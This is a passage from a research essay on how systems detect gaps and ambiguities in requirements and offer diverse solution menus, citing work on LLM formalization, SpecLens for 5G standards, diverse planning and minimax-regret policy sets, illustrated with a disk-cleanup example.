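The results were also unstable. When Maji ran the experiment three times, only 51.0% of documents stayed in the same category across all three runs for the newest pair, and 71.9% did for GPT-4.1-mini paired with itself. A system that flagged documents after a single comparison would often give a different result if the comparison were repeated.

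A simpler approach is to ask a model whether a requirement is ambiguous. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested this on programming tasks. They took 1,304 clear tasks and made four ambiguous versions of each. One version asks for a program to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 5].

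Most of the models flagged most of the requirements, clear or not. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 93.9% of the ambiguous versions of every type, but its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, stayed close to 50%. If half the requirements are ambiguous, flagging everything also gives a precision of 50%. The models in the study date from 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may do better.

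The same study gives some support to comparing samples instead. Yang and colleagues had models write several programs for each requirement and measured how often two programs gave different test results. On the easier tasks, ambiguity raised this rate from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4 and from 6.8% to 17.5% for DeepSeek-V3. When they pooled programs from five models on harder tasks, the rate was already 51.0% for clear requirements, and ambiguity raised it only to 57.3%. So disagreement carries some information about the text when the translator is good at the task, but otherwise ordinary mistakes make the effect of ambiguity hard to detect.

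Solver-checked disagreement also gives the author a disputed state to check, which a bare "yes, this is ambiguous" in answer to a direct question does not. The author can then decide the case or see that one translation was wrong.

### Why samples can agree on an ambiguous text

Nothing like DafnyCert's proof of strength exists for a sentence in English. If five translations agree, the solver has proved only that those five are equivalent, and a sixth that the model never wrote could still differ.

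Sampling can't reveal a reading that the model never produces, and five samples will often miss one that it produces rarely. Suppose a requirement has two legitimate readings and the model produces the less common one in one attempt out of ten. VERIMED would miss the ambiguity about 59% of the time, because that is the probability that all five samples follow the common reading (0.9⁵). If the model produces the less common reading once in 50 attempts, five samples would miss it about 90% of the time, and it would take about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

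Dai and colleagues found an example of this in a task that asked whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word. The description didn't cover the case where the word to be rotated is empty. When the model wrote in a standard logical notation, 13 of its 22 valid formalizations required the answer "true" for that case and two required "false". Dai and colleagues then had the same model formalize the task in two notations they had built for it, with different basic constructs. In one, eight of ten formalizations required "false", and in the other, all ten required "true". Someone who had used only the latter would have seen unanimous agreement and concluded that the text was clear.

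Changing the notation can therefore bring out hidden readings, but its effect is limited. On one set of tasks, Dai and colleagues found that 25.2% of pairs of wrong formalizations were wrong in the same way, a share that fell to 21.9% when they compared formalizations across their two notations.

Adding more models has similar limits, because models tend to share their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Those errors were on questions with a right answer, but models could also share a habit of reading a phrase one way, since they learn from much of the same text.

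There is also direct evidence that models underreact to ambiguity. *Correct-Detect* (2025) compared people with language models on sentences in which "she" might refer to either of two women. People's answers shifted markedly when nothing in the sentence showed which woman was meant, while the models' answers hardly changed. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) removed a key detail from clear questions and tested 16 measures of model uncertainty, including several based on agreement between samples. All 16 became worse at identifying bad answers when the test included these questions alongside the clear ones.

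Asking a model to list the possible readings may work better. Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list several interpretations in one response, and found that this gave more variety than independent samples, since the model generates each reading with the earlier ones in its context. A system could formalize each reading and use a solver to discard those that make no difference. But someone still has to decide which readings are plausible enough to list, and plausibility depends on how people use words.

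### The human model inside the translator

The step in VERIMED that flags requirements meets the weak reading of "without modeling the author". The prompt contains the variables and the requirement but nothing about who wrote the requirement, and each call starts afresh, so the author's identity can't affect the flags. Maji's second agent would not meet even the weak reading, because its instructions are to work out what the designers intended.

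The step that rewrites requirements is harder to defend. When the model turns "set rate or set volume" into "exactly the set rate", it fills a gap on the author's behalf. It either estimated what the author meant, which is intent inference, or picked a wording on which its samples would agree, which is hardly better because that choice had nothing to do with the author. A system that only flags gaps should stop at the disputed state and let the author answer.

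None of these systems meets the strict reading. The translator learned from human writing what people usually mean by "within" or "utilization", and Hall and Eiers describe its default as the most common reading in its training data. That is in effect a model of a typical author. This model is easy to overlook because the solver's part is exact and has no information about people.

The hidden model matters more here than it did in DafnyCert, where a language model only searched for evidence. A translator determines which readings reach the solver, so it can conceal gaps, and it will tend to conceal those where the task's author departs from common usage. Suppose the owner of the disk works with engineers who always use "utilization" to mean busy time. All five samples might translate it as space, the solver would confirm that they agree, and the agent would delete files from a disk whose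 only problem was slowness.

To meet the strict reading, a designer has to give up the language model, for instance by using a translator that recognises only sentences of a fixed form. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) note in *NeuroNL2LTL* that template-based translators give up expressiveness for reliability. Such a tool might define "between 33 and 40" as including both ends and reject any sentence that fits no template. The disk's owner would then have to learn the permitted forms and say which kind of utilization they meant before the tool would accept the request.

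## Which gaps deserve a flag, and which are freedom left on purpose?

A program that returns the numbers two lists have in common can usually return them in any order. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses such a program, SharedElements, to show why a test shouldn't demand a single output. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], both [4, 5] and [5, 4] are fine.

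Lahiri examined a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the numbers two lists share. It forbids repeats and numbers that aren't in both lists, but it lets the result leave out shared numbers, as does a similar specification that Amaral and colleagues found with MutDafny. If the lists share only 4 and 5, it accepts [4], [5] and the empty list as well as [4, 5] and [5, 4]. Lahiri's repair closes that gap, so only [4, 5] and [5, 4] pass. Nothing is wrong with the repaired specification, but it is still weak because it allows either order. A system that flagged every weak specification would flag both versions.

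Lahiri instead scores a specification by taking a correct output from a test suite, altering it in up to five ways, and measuring the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. GPT-4's specification scored 0.6 because it accepted alterations such as [4] and [5]. The alterations drop a number from the list or insert a random one, but they never reorder it, so [5, 4] is never tested. If they did, the repaired specification would score lower for accepting a correct answer. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which alterations count as mistakes. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) makes that decision explicit by calling a specification incomplete only if it accepts an output from a prepared list of invalid ones. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri holds that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

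### Why authors leave things open

Leaving the order open is often good design. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) advises specification writers to "free the implementer" and "embrace nondeterminism". If SharedElements had to return its numbers in ascending order, every version would have to sort them, even when nobody using the result cared about the order.

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), a paper on autonomous systems, distinguishes between leaving out unnecessary detail and leaving out something the specification needs to serve its purpose. Applying this distinction requires knowing the specification's purpose.

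Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar line for requests in ordinary language, based on whether the speaker has preferences about what the request leaves out. Someone who says "use any reasonable color scheme" may accept any of them, which the paper calls indifferent underspecification. Pragmatic underspecification is when the speaker has preferences and expects the listener to infer them, as in a request for "professional styling." Those preferences may be implicit, and some people discover them only after seeing a result. A system that doesn't model the speaker can't check for preferences, and the obvious substitute is to consider what would happen in the world if the point stayed open.

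### Gaps and forks in 5G standards

*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecLens, a system that works this way. It searches the 5G mobile network standards, which define each message's format in a formal notation but describe in English how equipment should respond. The notation permits far more combinations of messages and circumstances than the English covers.

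SpecLens treats each piece of equipment as a state machine, which is always in one of a set of states and may change state when a message arrives. For a state s and a message m, let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the standard allows. If the set has exactly one member, the standard determines the next state. Dang and colleagues call it a gap if the set is empty, because no rule applies, and a fork if the set has two or more members. Forks include both underspecified and ambiguous text.

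In *Instructions Unclear*, Klischies, Bogodukhov and colleagues give a simple example of a gap. A phone is either connected or disconnected, and it can receive the message "connect" or "disconnect". The rules cover connecting a disconnected phone and disconnecting a connected one, but not a "connect" message that reaches a phone already connected. The gap doesn't forbid a response, so the manufacturer has to choose what the phone does, and two manufacturers may choose differently.

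Dang and colleagues tried SpecLens on the standards for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and found a rule that can be followed in more than one way. A DNS server keeps a serial number for its records and must raise it after an update, but the standard doesn't specify by how much. After one update containing three changes, two server programs raised the number by one and another raised it by three.

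Klischies and colleagues had an expert write a formal model of the rules by hand, then used software to find the cases the model didn't cover. SpecLens instead has a language model read the English text one procedure at a time, with narrow questions about whether a rule applies to a message, what effect the message has, the order of events, and whether something must eventually happen.

### Two filters that don't mention the author

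SpecLens doesn't report every gap and fork. It first requires that the state in question be reachable, meaning that some sequence of events can lead to it. A missing rule for an unreachable state has no effect. For example, SpecLens wouldn't report a missing rule for what to do when the 100 GB disk holds 120 GB.

The other filter is observable divergence. The language model lists two to four responses that the text allows and writes each as a step of a small state machine. Ordinary code, not the model, then compares the responses in pairs. It checks whether they make different decisions, such as accepting or rejecting the message, then whether they lead to different states, then whether they send different replies. Two states count as different only if some later message would get different treatment in each. If the responses match on all three, SpecLens drops the finding. In the disk example,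 a plan to delete both the cache and the program files doesn't specify which to delete first. The disk ends up the same either way, so this filter would drop the question.

Both filters depend on what the text allows and what the equipment would do, not on what the standard's writers wanted. A language model still has to read the text, though.

### What SpecLens found

Dang and colleagues ran SpecLens on 36 procedures from six protocols, using GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, and it produced 197 findings. For 40 of these, a code review confirmed that two independent 5G implementations, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, handled the case differently. Two experts checked the other 157 against the standards, and both accepted 145. In total, either the code or both experts supported 185 of the 197 findings (94%).

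The researchers also tested findings from three language models by running the relevant parts of the two implementations, and 60 cases produced different behaviour. The implementations took conflicting actions in 32 cases, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. They ended in inconsistent states in 16 cases and sent inconsistent notifications in 12.

One of the 60 concerns a command the core network sends to a base station to close some of a phone's data sessions, each identified by a number. The standard has no rule for a number that matches no active session, although live networks routinely produce such stale entries. OpenAirInterface skips the stale number, closes the other sessions and keeps the phone connected. srsRAN rejects the whole command and drops all the phone's sessions and its signalling connection, so an attacker able to insert one bogus number into a routine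 command could disconnect the phone.

SpecLens probably misses many of the openings in these standards. Dang and colleagues couldn't measure what share it found, because nobody has a complete list, but only 5% to 17% of the findings came from all three models they compared.

They also tested two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without the scaffold, their term for the state-machine questions and checks around the language model. The models received the whole specifications and could work however they liked. They returned 530 findings, of which 244 (46%) were genuine underspecification. In another 185 (35%), the models mistook freedom that the standard allows on purpose for a defect. In one of these, a model called the rules for pre-empting traffic underspecified while quoting the clause that leaves the process to the network operator. The remaining 101 were mostly malformed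 messages, matters that another document covers, and editorial slips. The models also missed things. In four procedures where SpecLens had 36 findings, the better of the two models' answers fully matched only 14.

This fits language models' tendency to flag clear requirements along with ambiguous ones. But the gap between 94% and 46% overstates what the scaffold achieves, because the two sets were judged by different criteria. The experts accepted a SpecLens finding if no statement in the standard settled the case. They didn't have to decide whether the standard's writers had left it open deliberately, whereas the categories for the other set separated deliberate freedom from underspecification.

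### Measuring how much is open

A system could instead rank openings by size. The simplest measure counts solutions. The disk request accepts 13 of 16 plans. Wagner and colleagues define a related quantity, task specificity, which measures how much information about the intended output the result must carry to be acceptable. When all outputs are equally likely, it is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs divided by the number of acceptable ones. For the disk request as worded, that gives

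log₂(16 / 13) ≈ 0.3 bits

out of the 4 bits needed to pick one plan. But Wagner and colleagues count an output as acceptable only if it also meets the constraints that the user intended and didn't state. If the owner silently wants to keep the drafts, five plans are acceptable and the specificity is log₂(16 / 5), or about 1.7 bits. A system without a model of the owner can calculate only the first number.

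Counting is harder for systems that run indefinitely, such as a controller that must keep responding to signals. Engineers specify these systems in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "always" and "eventually", and a satisfiable formula generally allows infinitely many behaviours. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) therefore counts only behaviours up to a chosen length, and uses the count to measure how many behaviours a change to a specification preserves or removes.

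*A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) compares how loose requirements are by how quickly the number of behaviours they allow grows. Suppose a system has three on-off signals, a, b and c, which gives eight combinations at each step. "Always a and b" allows two combinations per step, and "always c" allows four. Neither requirement implies the other, so we can't tell from logic alone which is looser. But after n steps, the first allows 2ⁿ histories and the second 4ⁿ. One measure of this growth, called entropy, is the base-8 logarithm of the number of histories divided by n. It is 1/3 for the first requirement and 2/3 for the second.

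Entropy can mislead because it gives "eventually a stays on forever" a score of 1, the same as no requirement at all. The requirement rules out no finite history, since the signal can always settle later. Cavezza and colleagues prefer the Hausdorff dimension, a measure from fractal geometry that here reflects the freedom left once the system has settled. If a is the only signal, that freedom is zero. They wanted to find weak assumptions about a system's surroundings, because a controller that assumes less works in more places, so a higher score is usually better in their setting.

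None of these measures shows how much an opening matters. Suppose the disk's owner lets the agent choose any of a million names for the compressed log file. Eight of the 13 plans compress the logs, so the number of admissible results rises from 13 to 8,000,005, but the owner has no more reason to worry. A choice between two plans can matter far more if one of them deletes the only copy of a thesis. Klischies and colleagues found 58 cases of undefined behaviour in the mobile standards they studied, and five of these led to security vulnerabilities in the phones they tested.

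Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, use a different unit, the decisions that a programmer has to make. They define determinacy as the share of these decisions that would be the same in every conforming program. To estimate it, they had several language models move database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and measured how often the models agreed. Three models agreed on 83.1% of decisions with no specification and on 83.8% with a full one. Most of the agreement came from shared habits, so it could hide points that the specification left open. Some of the disagreement was trivial. In about 20 of the 75 pieces of code, the models differed in one category only because they had invented different types for internal variables, which no specification would try to settle.

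### Can consequences stand in for purpose?

Size doesn't separate serious gaps from harmless ones, so the case for leaving the author out depends on judging gaps by their consequences. This works well for dismissing gaps, because if two outcomes never lead to a difference that anyone could notice, the author has little reason to prefer one. *The Right Kind of Non-Determinism* (Kamburjan and Wasser, 2022) offers a strict version of this test. The programming language C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates some expressions. Kamburjan and Wasser translate a C program into a model that includes every possible order and use a theorem prover to check that a stated property holds for all of them. If the proof succeeds, the freedom can't break that property, whatever reason the designers of C had for allowing it.

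Judging a gap by its consequences also works in some serious cases. It is hard to think of a reason for a mobile network standard to let a stale number disconnect a phone on some equipment but not on others. Even if its authors left that point open deliberately, they would probably want to know about the result.

Differences that people can see and the author welcomes are harder to filter out. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" doesn't want a flag about the choice, even though two schemes would look different. The pre-emption rules in 5G raise the same problem. They could pass both filters, because operators can reach the situation and their equipment will behave differently. The only protection against a mistaken flag is the clause that leaves the choice to the operator, which a language model has to interpret correctly. Some deliberate freedom seems to have been flagged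 anyway. In their list of the 60 confirmed cases, Dang and colleagues describe as discretionary the choice of whether to schedule pauses in which a phone measures other signals. They acknowledge that SpecLens can't judge intent, and they leave a person to decide whether to close a gap or document it.

How much a difference matters can also depend on who relies on the result. The DNS serial number doesn't affect ordinary lookups, because servers that copy the records check only whether the number is newer. But under the same standard text, a program that predicts the exact next number will fail on a server that counts each change separately.

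Observable divergence is a good test for 5G partly because such standards exist to let equipment from different companies work together, which makes a difference between two products suspect. SharedElements has no such purpose, and two versions that return the numbers in different orders can both be right. SpecLens doesn't model the individuals who wrote the standard, but its filter relies on a purpose that everyone in the field shares. A request to clear a disk gives an agent no such purpose to rely on.

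The experts judged whether the text settled each case, which takes knowledge of how engineers read standards, but they weren't asked what the authors had wanted. In *RFCScope*, Pawagi, Shao and colleagues also reported problems to the people who wrote the documents. Their system found 31 logical ambiguities, a category that includes contradictions as well as missing rules, in 14 recent internet standards. The authors had confirmed eight by publication, and three had become official corrections. The other 23 weren't necessarily wrong, since the figures don't show how many the authors had considered. Still, an author's agreement is evidence about purpose that an expert's reading of the text can't provide.

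Authors can also provide that evidence in advance by marking what they leave open. Grynets and colleagues require every undecided point in a specification to appear in a list of open questions and treat silence as a defect. This makes documents easier to check, but it didn't change how language models behaved. When the researchers told two models to stop and flag undecided points instead of guessing, the precision of the models' flags stayed at about 35% and 37%.

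A system that compares outcomes in code could use such marks more reliably. Each of the 13 plans leaves different files on the disk, so a system that checked only for observable divergence would flag every choice among them. If the owner writes that the cache and the program files don't matter, the system can ignore differences that involve only those two. The 13 plans then fall into four groups: delete the drafts, compress the logs, do both, or do neither.

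## How can a system return several solutions that differ in kind?

After setting aside the gaps that don't matter, a system still has to resolve the rest. It could predict which plan the disk's owner would prefer and carry out that plan. Or it could offer the owner several plans that complete the task in different ways. The owner's choice then supplies the missing preference, so the system doesn't have to predict it.

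A menu of all 13 plans would be tedious to read. The system can cut it to the three plans in which every action is needed: delete the drafts, compress the logs, or delete both the cache and the program files.

Each of the other ten plans adds actions to one of these three. Leaving them out is a small decision made for the owner, who might prefer a longer plan if they want as much free space as possible.

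In larger tasks an agent can't list every plan, and ruling out plans with unnecessary actions may still leave thousands. Researchers in planning, engineering and machine learning have therefore looked for ways to pick a few solutions that differ from one another.

### Plans that have little in common

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, considered a planner that has no information about its user's preferences. They had it return several dissimilar plans, in the hope that the user would like at least one. Their simplest measure of the distance between plans p and q compares A(p) and A(q), the sets of actions in each:

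δ(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|

The distance between two plans is the fraction of their combined actions that appear in only one of them. Compressing the logs is at distance 1/2 from compressing the logs and deleting the cache, because one of the two actions, deleting the cache, appears only in the second plan. No two of the three plans on the menu share an action, so each is at distance 1 from the others.

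The same formula works for causal links. A causal link connects an action that makes a condition true to a later action that requires it, so this version measures how much two plans differ in the way their steps depend on each other.

Another distance compares the states each plan passes through. The planner simulates both plans, compares the facts that are true after each step, and averages the differences. If one plan is longer, the planner can count each extra step as a complete difference or compare it with the shorter plan's final state. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans share no actions, so their action distance is 1. Their state distance is 13/18 (about 0.72) under the first rule and 0.5 under the second.

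The choice of distance between plans affects which solutions the system returns. Suppose the agent can compress the logs with either of two programs. A distance based on actions puts the two plans at distance 1, because running each program counts as a different action. A state distance would put them close together, because the disk ends up almost the same.

After choosing a distance, the planner looks for k plans that are all at least d apart from one another. On the disk, with d = 1, the menu above is the only set of three plans that qualifies, and no set of four does.

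Nguyen and colleagues assume that users are less likely to be indifferent between plans that differ a lot. They show why this would help with an example of five plans, of which the user likes two best, two less, and one least. If the planner picks two plans that the user ranks equally, the menu has a 1/2 chance of including a favourite, compared with 3/4 if it picks two that the user ranks differently. The assumption will sometimes fail. For example, an owner who cares only about the thesis is indifferent between compressing the logs and deleting both the cache and the program files, however different those plans are.

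Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on logistics problems. Their planner found one plan at a time and required each new plan to be at least a distance d from every earlier one. They compared it with a version that made random choices and had no distance requirement. On the hardest problem, the random version took an average of 6,106 seconds to find each plan, while the version that enforced action distance took 179 seconds. The random version's plans were also closer together in 15 of the 18 comparisons. These results show that a planner can find dissimilar plans efficiently, but not that people like the plans they are offered.

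A planner can also increase the distance between plans by adding useless actions. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that two plans sometimes differed mostly because one had many more actions, which could make it much worse. They tried requiring each plan to contribute a minimum share of the difference. In the disk example, removing plans with unnecessary actions has a similar effect.

They also studied cases where the planner has some information about users, such as that they care about time and cost, but not how they weigh the two. A planner that used this information produced better menus than one that optimized only for diversity on 56 of 60 problems. This result is partly built in, because "better" here means a lower expected combination of time and cost, which the planner using the information was designed to minimize. Diversity is a substitute for knowledge of preferences, and a planner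 with reliable knowledge can do better, but it has to include a simple model of the person.

Some later planners rely on a designer to decide which differences count. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) describes a method that starts from a chosen list of features. The planner finds a plan, forbids all plans that behave the same way on those features, and searches again until it has enough plans or none remain. If the only feature for the disk is whether the drafts survive, the planner stops after two plans.

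*Polyscene* (2026), which uses planners to write sets of stories for scenario exercises, also requires every plan to stay within a cost bound. Without a limit like this, a planner set to find different plans could return ones that nobody would consider.

### Tolerating a small loss

Models of energy systems usually return only the cheapest design, but designs that cost slightly more can be very different. To find these, engineers use a method from public planning called modeling to generate alternatives. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025) cites an early version, which its inventors illustrated with a land-use problem.

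The engineer first finds the cheapest design x\* and its cost f(x\*). The next step is to decide how much extra cost is tolerable, as a fraction ε. The near-optimal designs are all those that satisfy

f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f(x\*)

Within that set, the method searches for designs as different as possible from the cheapest one, rather than reducing the cost further. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), which compares ways of importing fuels made with electricity, sets ε at 10%.

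The tolerated loss leaves room for goals that are missing from the model. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) explains that an engineer who optimizes for several goals has to state each one clearly. Near-optimal alternatives can serve goals that nobody has managed to put into a formula, because a person can recognise a good design after seeing it.

The size of the tolerance matters in the disk example too. Suppose the system ranks plans by their number of actions. If it allows only the minimum, the owner will see at most two plans, deleting the drafts and compressing the logs, which take one action each. If it allows one extra action, eight plans qualify, including the only one of the 13 that leaves both the drafts and the logs alone, which is to delete the cache and the program files.

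Comparing many near-optimal solutions also shows what they have in common. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) calls investments that appear in all of them must-haves, and those that appear in none must-avoids. Suppose the owner had asked to get the disk below 79%, which requires freeing more than 17 GB. Only three plans free that much, and all three delete the drafts and compress the logs. It would then be useful to report that the target can't be met without deleting the drafts, and the owner might change the target.

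If a search misses some near-optimal designs, it can wrongly label a feature a must-have. *ORACLE* (2025) points out that the usual methods rarely guarantee that they have covered the near-optimal designs or sampled them without bias. Its method approximates the whole near-optimal set from inside and outside, refining both approximations until their boundaries nearly meet. This works for convex models, in which any blend of two acceptable designs, such as two power systems, is also acceptable. There is no plan halfway between compressing the logs and deleting the only copy of a thesis, so for yes-or-no choices like these, a system has to search the combinations themselves.

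### Menus that limit the worst-case loss

A set of solutions can be diverse and still include nothing suitable for some people. Another approach starts with a list of possible situations and chooses the set so that, for each situation, at least one solution is close to the best possible.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, developed a method for this called KAPS. Each possible situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the states the world can be in, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Let V(M, π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average in situation M, with later rewards discounted, and let V\*(M) be the most that any policy could earn there. The regret of using π in M is the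 difference:

regret(M, π) = V\*(M) − V(M, π)

A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret across all the situations as small as possible. If the system can prepare k policies and somebody will later pick the best one for the actual situation, it should choose the policies that achieve

min over π₁, …, πₖ of max over M of min over i of [V\*(M) − V(M, πᵢ)]

The first minimum selects the menu, the maximum finds the situation that the menu serves worst, and the last minimum represents the later choice from the menu. Unlike an average, this formula does not require probabilities for the situations.

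Lutz and colleagues consider cases like a rescue team preparing for a disaster area. The team doesn't know which roads will be blocked, but someone will inspect the area before the mission begins. Preparing a plan for every possible layout would take too much training, so the team prepares a few and picks one after the inspection.

Lutz and colleagues proved that finding the best menu is NP-hard even when k = 1, although an optimal policy for one known MDP takes only polynomial time to compute. They reduced a standard hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, to choosing a policy. Each variable in the formula becomes a state, where the policy picks "true" or "false". Each clause becomes a separate situation, in which the policy earns the reward only if its choices make that clause true. A policy with zero regret in every situation therefore exists exactly when some assignment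 makes the whole formula true.

KAPS still solves moderately sized cases exactly. It searches over ways of grouping the situations, and for each grouping it searches for the best policy for each group to share. It discards branches that can't beat the best menu found so far. On a machine-maintenance problem with two policies, it found the best answer and proved it was optimal within about 100 seconds for up to 501 states or 100 situations.

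In every benchmark, the largest reduction in regret came from adding a second policy. In a power-management problem and one about crossing a frozen lake, the second policy removed all regret. If this held for underspecified tasks, a system could offer two options with little regret.

KAPS was built for uncertain environments, but its situations may also differ in their rewards. The maintenance benchmark already varies the cost of labour and materials. So each situation could be the same disk with a different goal. Suppose losing valuable drafts or altering important logs reduces the owner's reward by 100 units, and having to rebuild the cache and program files reduces it by 10. The table shows the regret of each plan under three possible goals.

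| Plan | Only the drafts matter | Only the logs matter | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Compress the logs | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Delete the cache and program files | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The best single plan is to delete the cache and program files, which has a worst-case regret of 10. Adding either of the other two plans leaves the worst case at 10, and offering only the other two raises it to 90. Offering all three reduces it to zero. The entire improvement over the best single plan comes from adding the third option, so the pattern in the benchmarks doesn't always hold.

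When the uncertainty is about the goal, the numbers are also harder to justify, because comparing regrets across goals requires a common scale. In the table, that scale comes from my assumptions about how much the owner would mind each loss. If I had set the figure for rebuilding at 150 units, deleting the cache and program files would no longer be the best single plan. A menu that includes the best plan for every goal has zero regret on any scale, so the comparison matters only when the menu is too small to cover every goal.

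Someone also has to list the possible goals. Engineers can use a map to list the roads that might be blocked, but a list of things an owner might care about is close to a model of the owner. An inspector can find out which roads are blocked, but only the owner can say which goal is right. The formula assumes that the owner always picks the best option offered. Regret can also help a system decide what to ask, but here it only determines what to offer.

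### Learning several rules from the same examples

In machine learning, the training data can leave a task underspecified. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the program could learn to classify photographs by the animal or by the background. Either rule would label every training photograph correctly, but the background rule would label a cow in the desert as a camel.

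The DivDis method trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must label the training photographs correctly. The method also gives the heads new photographs without labels and trains them to make statistically independent predictions, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict another's. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to a background detector on the new photographs would still be using the background.

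A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Like the witnesses in DafnyCert, these photographs are cases where two acceptable solutions differ. In tests where a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four new labels outperformed two methods that adjusted an ordinary network using 128 new labels.

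Later work has been less encouraging about diversity as a general solution. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with a similar method that rewards disagreement directly, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). DivDis did best when the misleading feature was unrelated to the right answer in the new photographs, while the other method did best when that feature always pointed to the wrong answer. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points outside the conditions that suited it. Using the second-best type of network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement.

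Benoit and colleagues also proved that a set of rules can be very diverse without containing a good one. For example, suppose two new photographs both show cows, and each rule labels them cow or camel. The three wrong labellings are cow and camel, camel and cow, and camel and camel. No two of these agree on more than one photograph, so they count as diverse, yet none gets more than one photograph right. DivDis works when the network already tends to learn sensible rules, and it then uses diversity to choose among them.

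Researchers have since relaxed some of the method's requirements. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for the separate set of unlabelled examples. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) trained rules that disagree on only some of the new examples, a sensible approach when most are unambiguous.

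Another successor used the menu of solutions to model a person. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained many heads on people's judgements of which chatbot answers are better. Different heads can capture different ways of reading those judgements. The system then takes one to five judgements from a particular user and gives more weight to the heads that agree with them. This raised accuracy on 32 personalization tasks, but the weighted heads now predict what that user will prefer. A system that stores its owner's past choices from the menu and uses them to fill the next gap would also be modeling a person.

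### What makes two solutions different in kind?

Each of these methods requires a designer to choose a measure of difference, and no neutral measure is available. In his ugly duckling theorem of 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved that unless some properties count for more than others, any two different things are as similar as any other two.

The proof treats a property as the set of things that have it. The menu's three plans have 2³ = 8 such sets, from the empty set to the set of all three. Two of the eight sets contain both deleting the drafts and compressing the logs, and two contain neither, so these plans agree on four properties and differ on four. The same is true of any other pair. For all 13 plans there are 8,192 properties, and any two plans agree on 4,096 of them.

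Some of these properties have familiar names, such as "frees exactly 7 GB", which applies to deleting the drafts and to compressing the logs, and "is reversible", which applies to compressing the logs and to deleting the cache and program files. Most of the others are arbitrary collections that nobody would name. If all the properties count equally, compressing the logs with one program differs as much from compressing them with another as from deleting the thesis.

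In practice everyone gives some properties more weight than others, and the theorem means that a system must do so to report that two plans differ in kind. Nguyen and colleagues weight actions, states or causal links. DivDis gets its weighting from the unlabelled photographs, which Lee and colleagues describe as specifying the variations that matter most to us.

A system that doesn't model people can weight the differences between solutions by their effects on the world. The 5G tool SpecLens gives no weight to differences that never affect how equipment behaves, and the same rule would treat the two compression programs as one option if their results were interchangeable. A system could also give most weight to irreversible changes. Deleting the drafts would then be one kind of plan, and the other two plans would be another. A system can check the facts behind these weights, such as whether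 a backup exists, and the weights stay the same whoever gives the task.

I think this is a good reply to the theorem, but a partial one, because effects have no natural unit. Suppose the drafts are 12 files and the cache is 3,000. Deleting the cache is then 250 times as large a change as deleting the drafts if we count files, but only four-sevenths as large if we count gigabytes. Reversibility can mislead too. If the logs are evidence in a lawsuit, compressing them may be the most serious of the possible actions, even though the agent can restore every byte. Someone has to choose the unit and the weights, and that choice may indirectly bring back a model of people.

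### The burden of choosing

Choosing from a menu also takes the person time. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a user could find the right plan in a large set, and Lutz and colleagues limit the number of policies because each may need training, checks or official approval. The number of options grows quickly with the number of gaps. A task with ten independent gaps, each with two possible answers, has 1,024 completions.

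Presenting the gaps one at a time would reduce this to ten choices, but only if the gaps are independent. On the disk they aren't, since an owner who agrees to delete the drafts no longer needs to compress the logs. A system could instead offer a few complete plans first and leave the smaller choices until the owner has picked a plan.

The description of each option matters as much as the number of options. If a menu listed only the steps each option takes and the space it frees, deleting the drafts and compressing the logs would look interchangeable, so the menu should also state that the drafts have no backup.

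The system can also lose some of the benefit if it puts first the option it expects the owner to accept. It then needs a model of approval again, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits applies. A fixed rule, such as listing reversible plans first, avoids that.

### When every option has the same flaw

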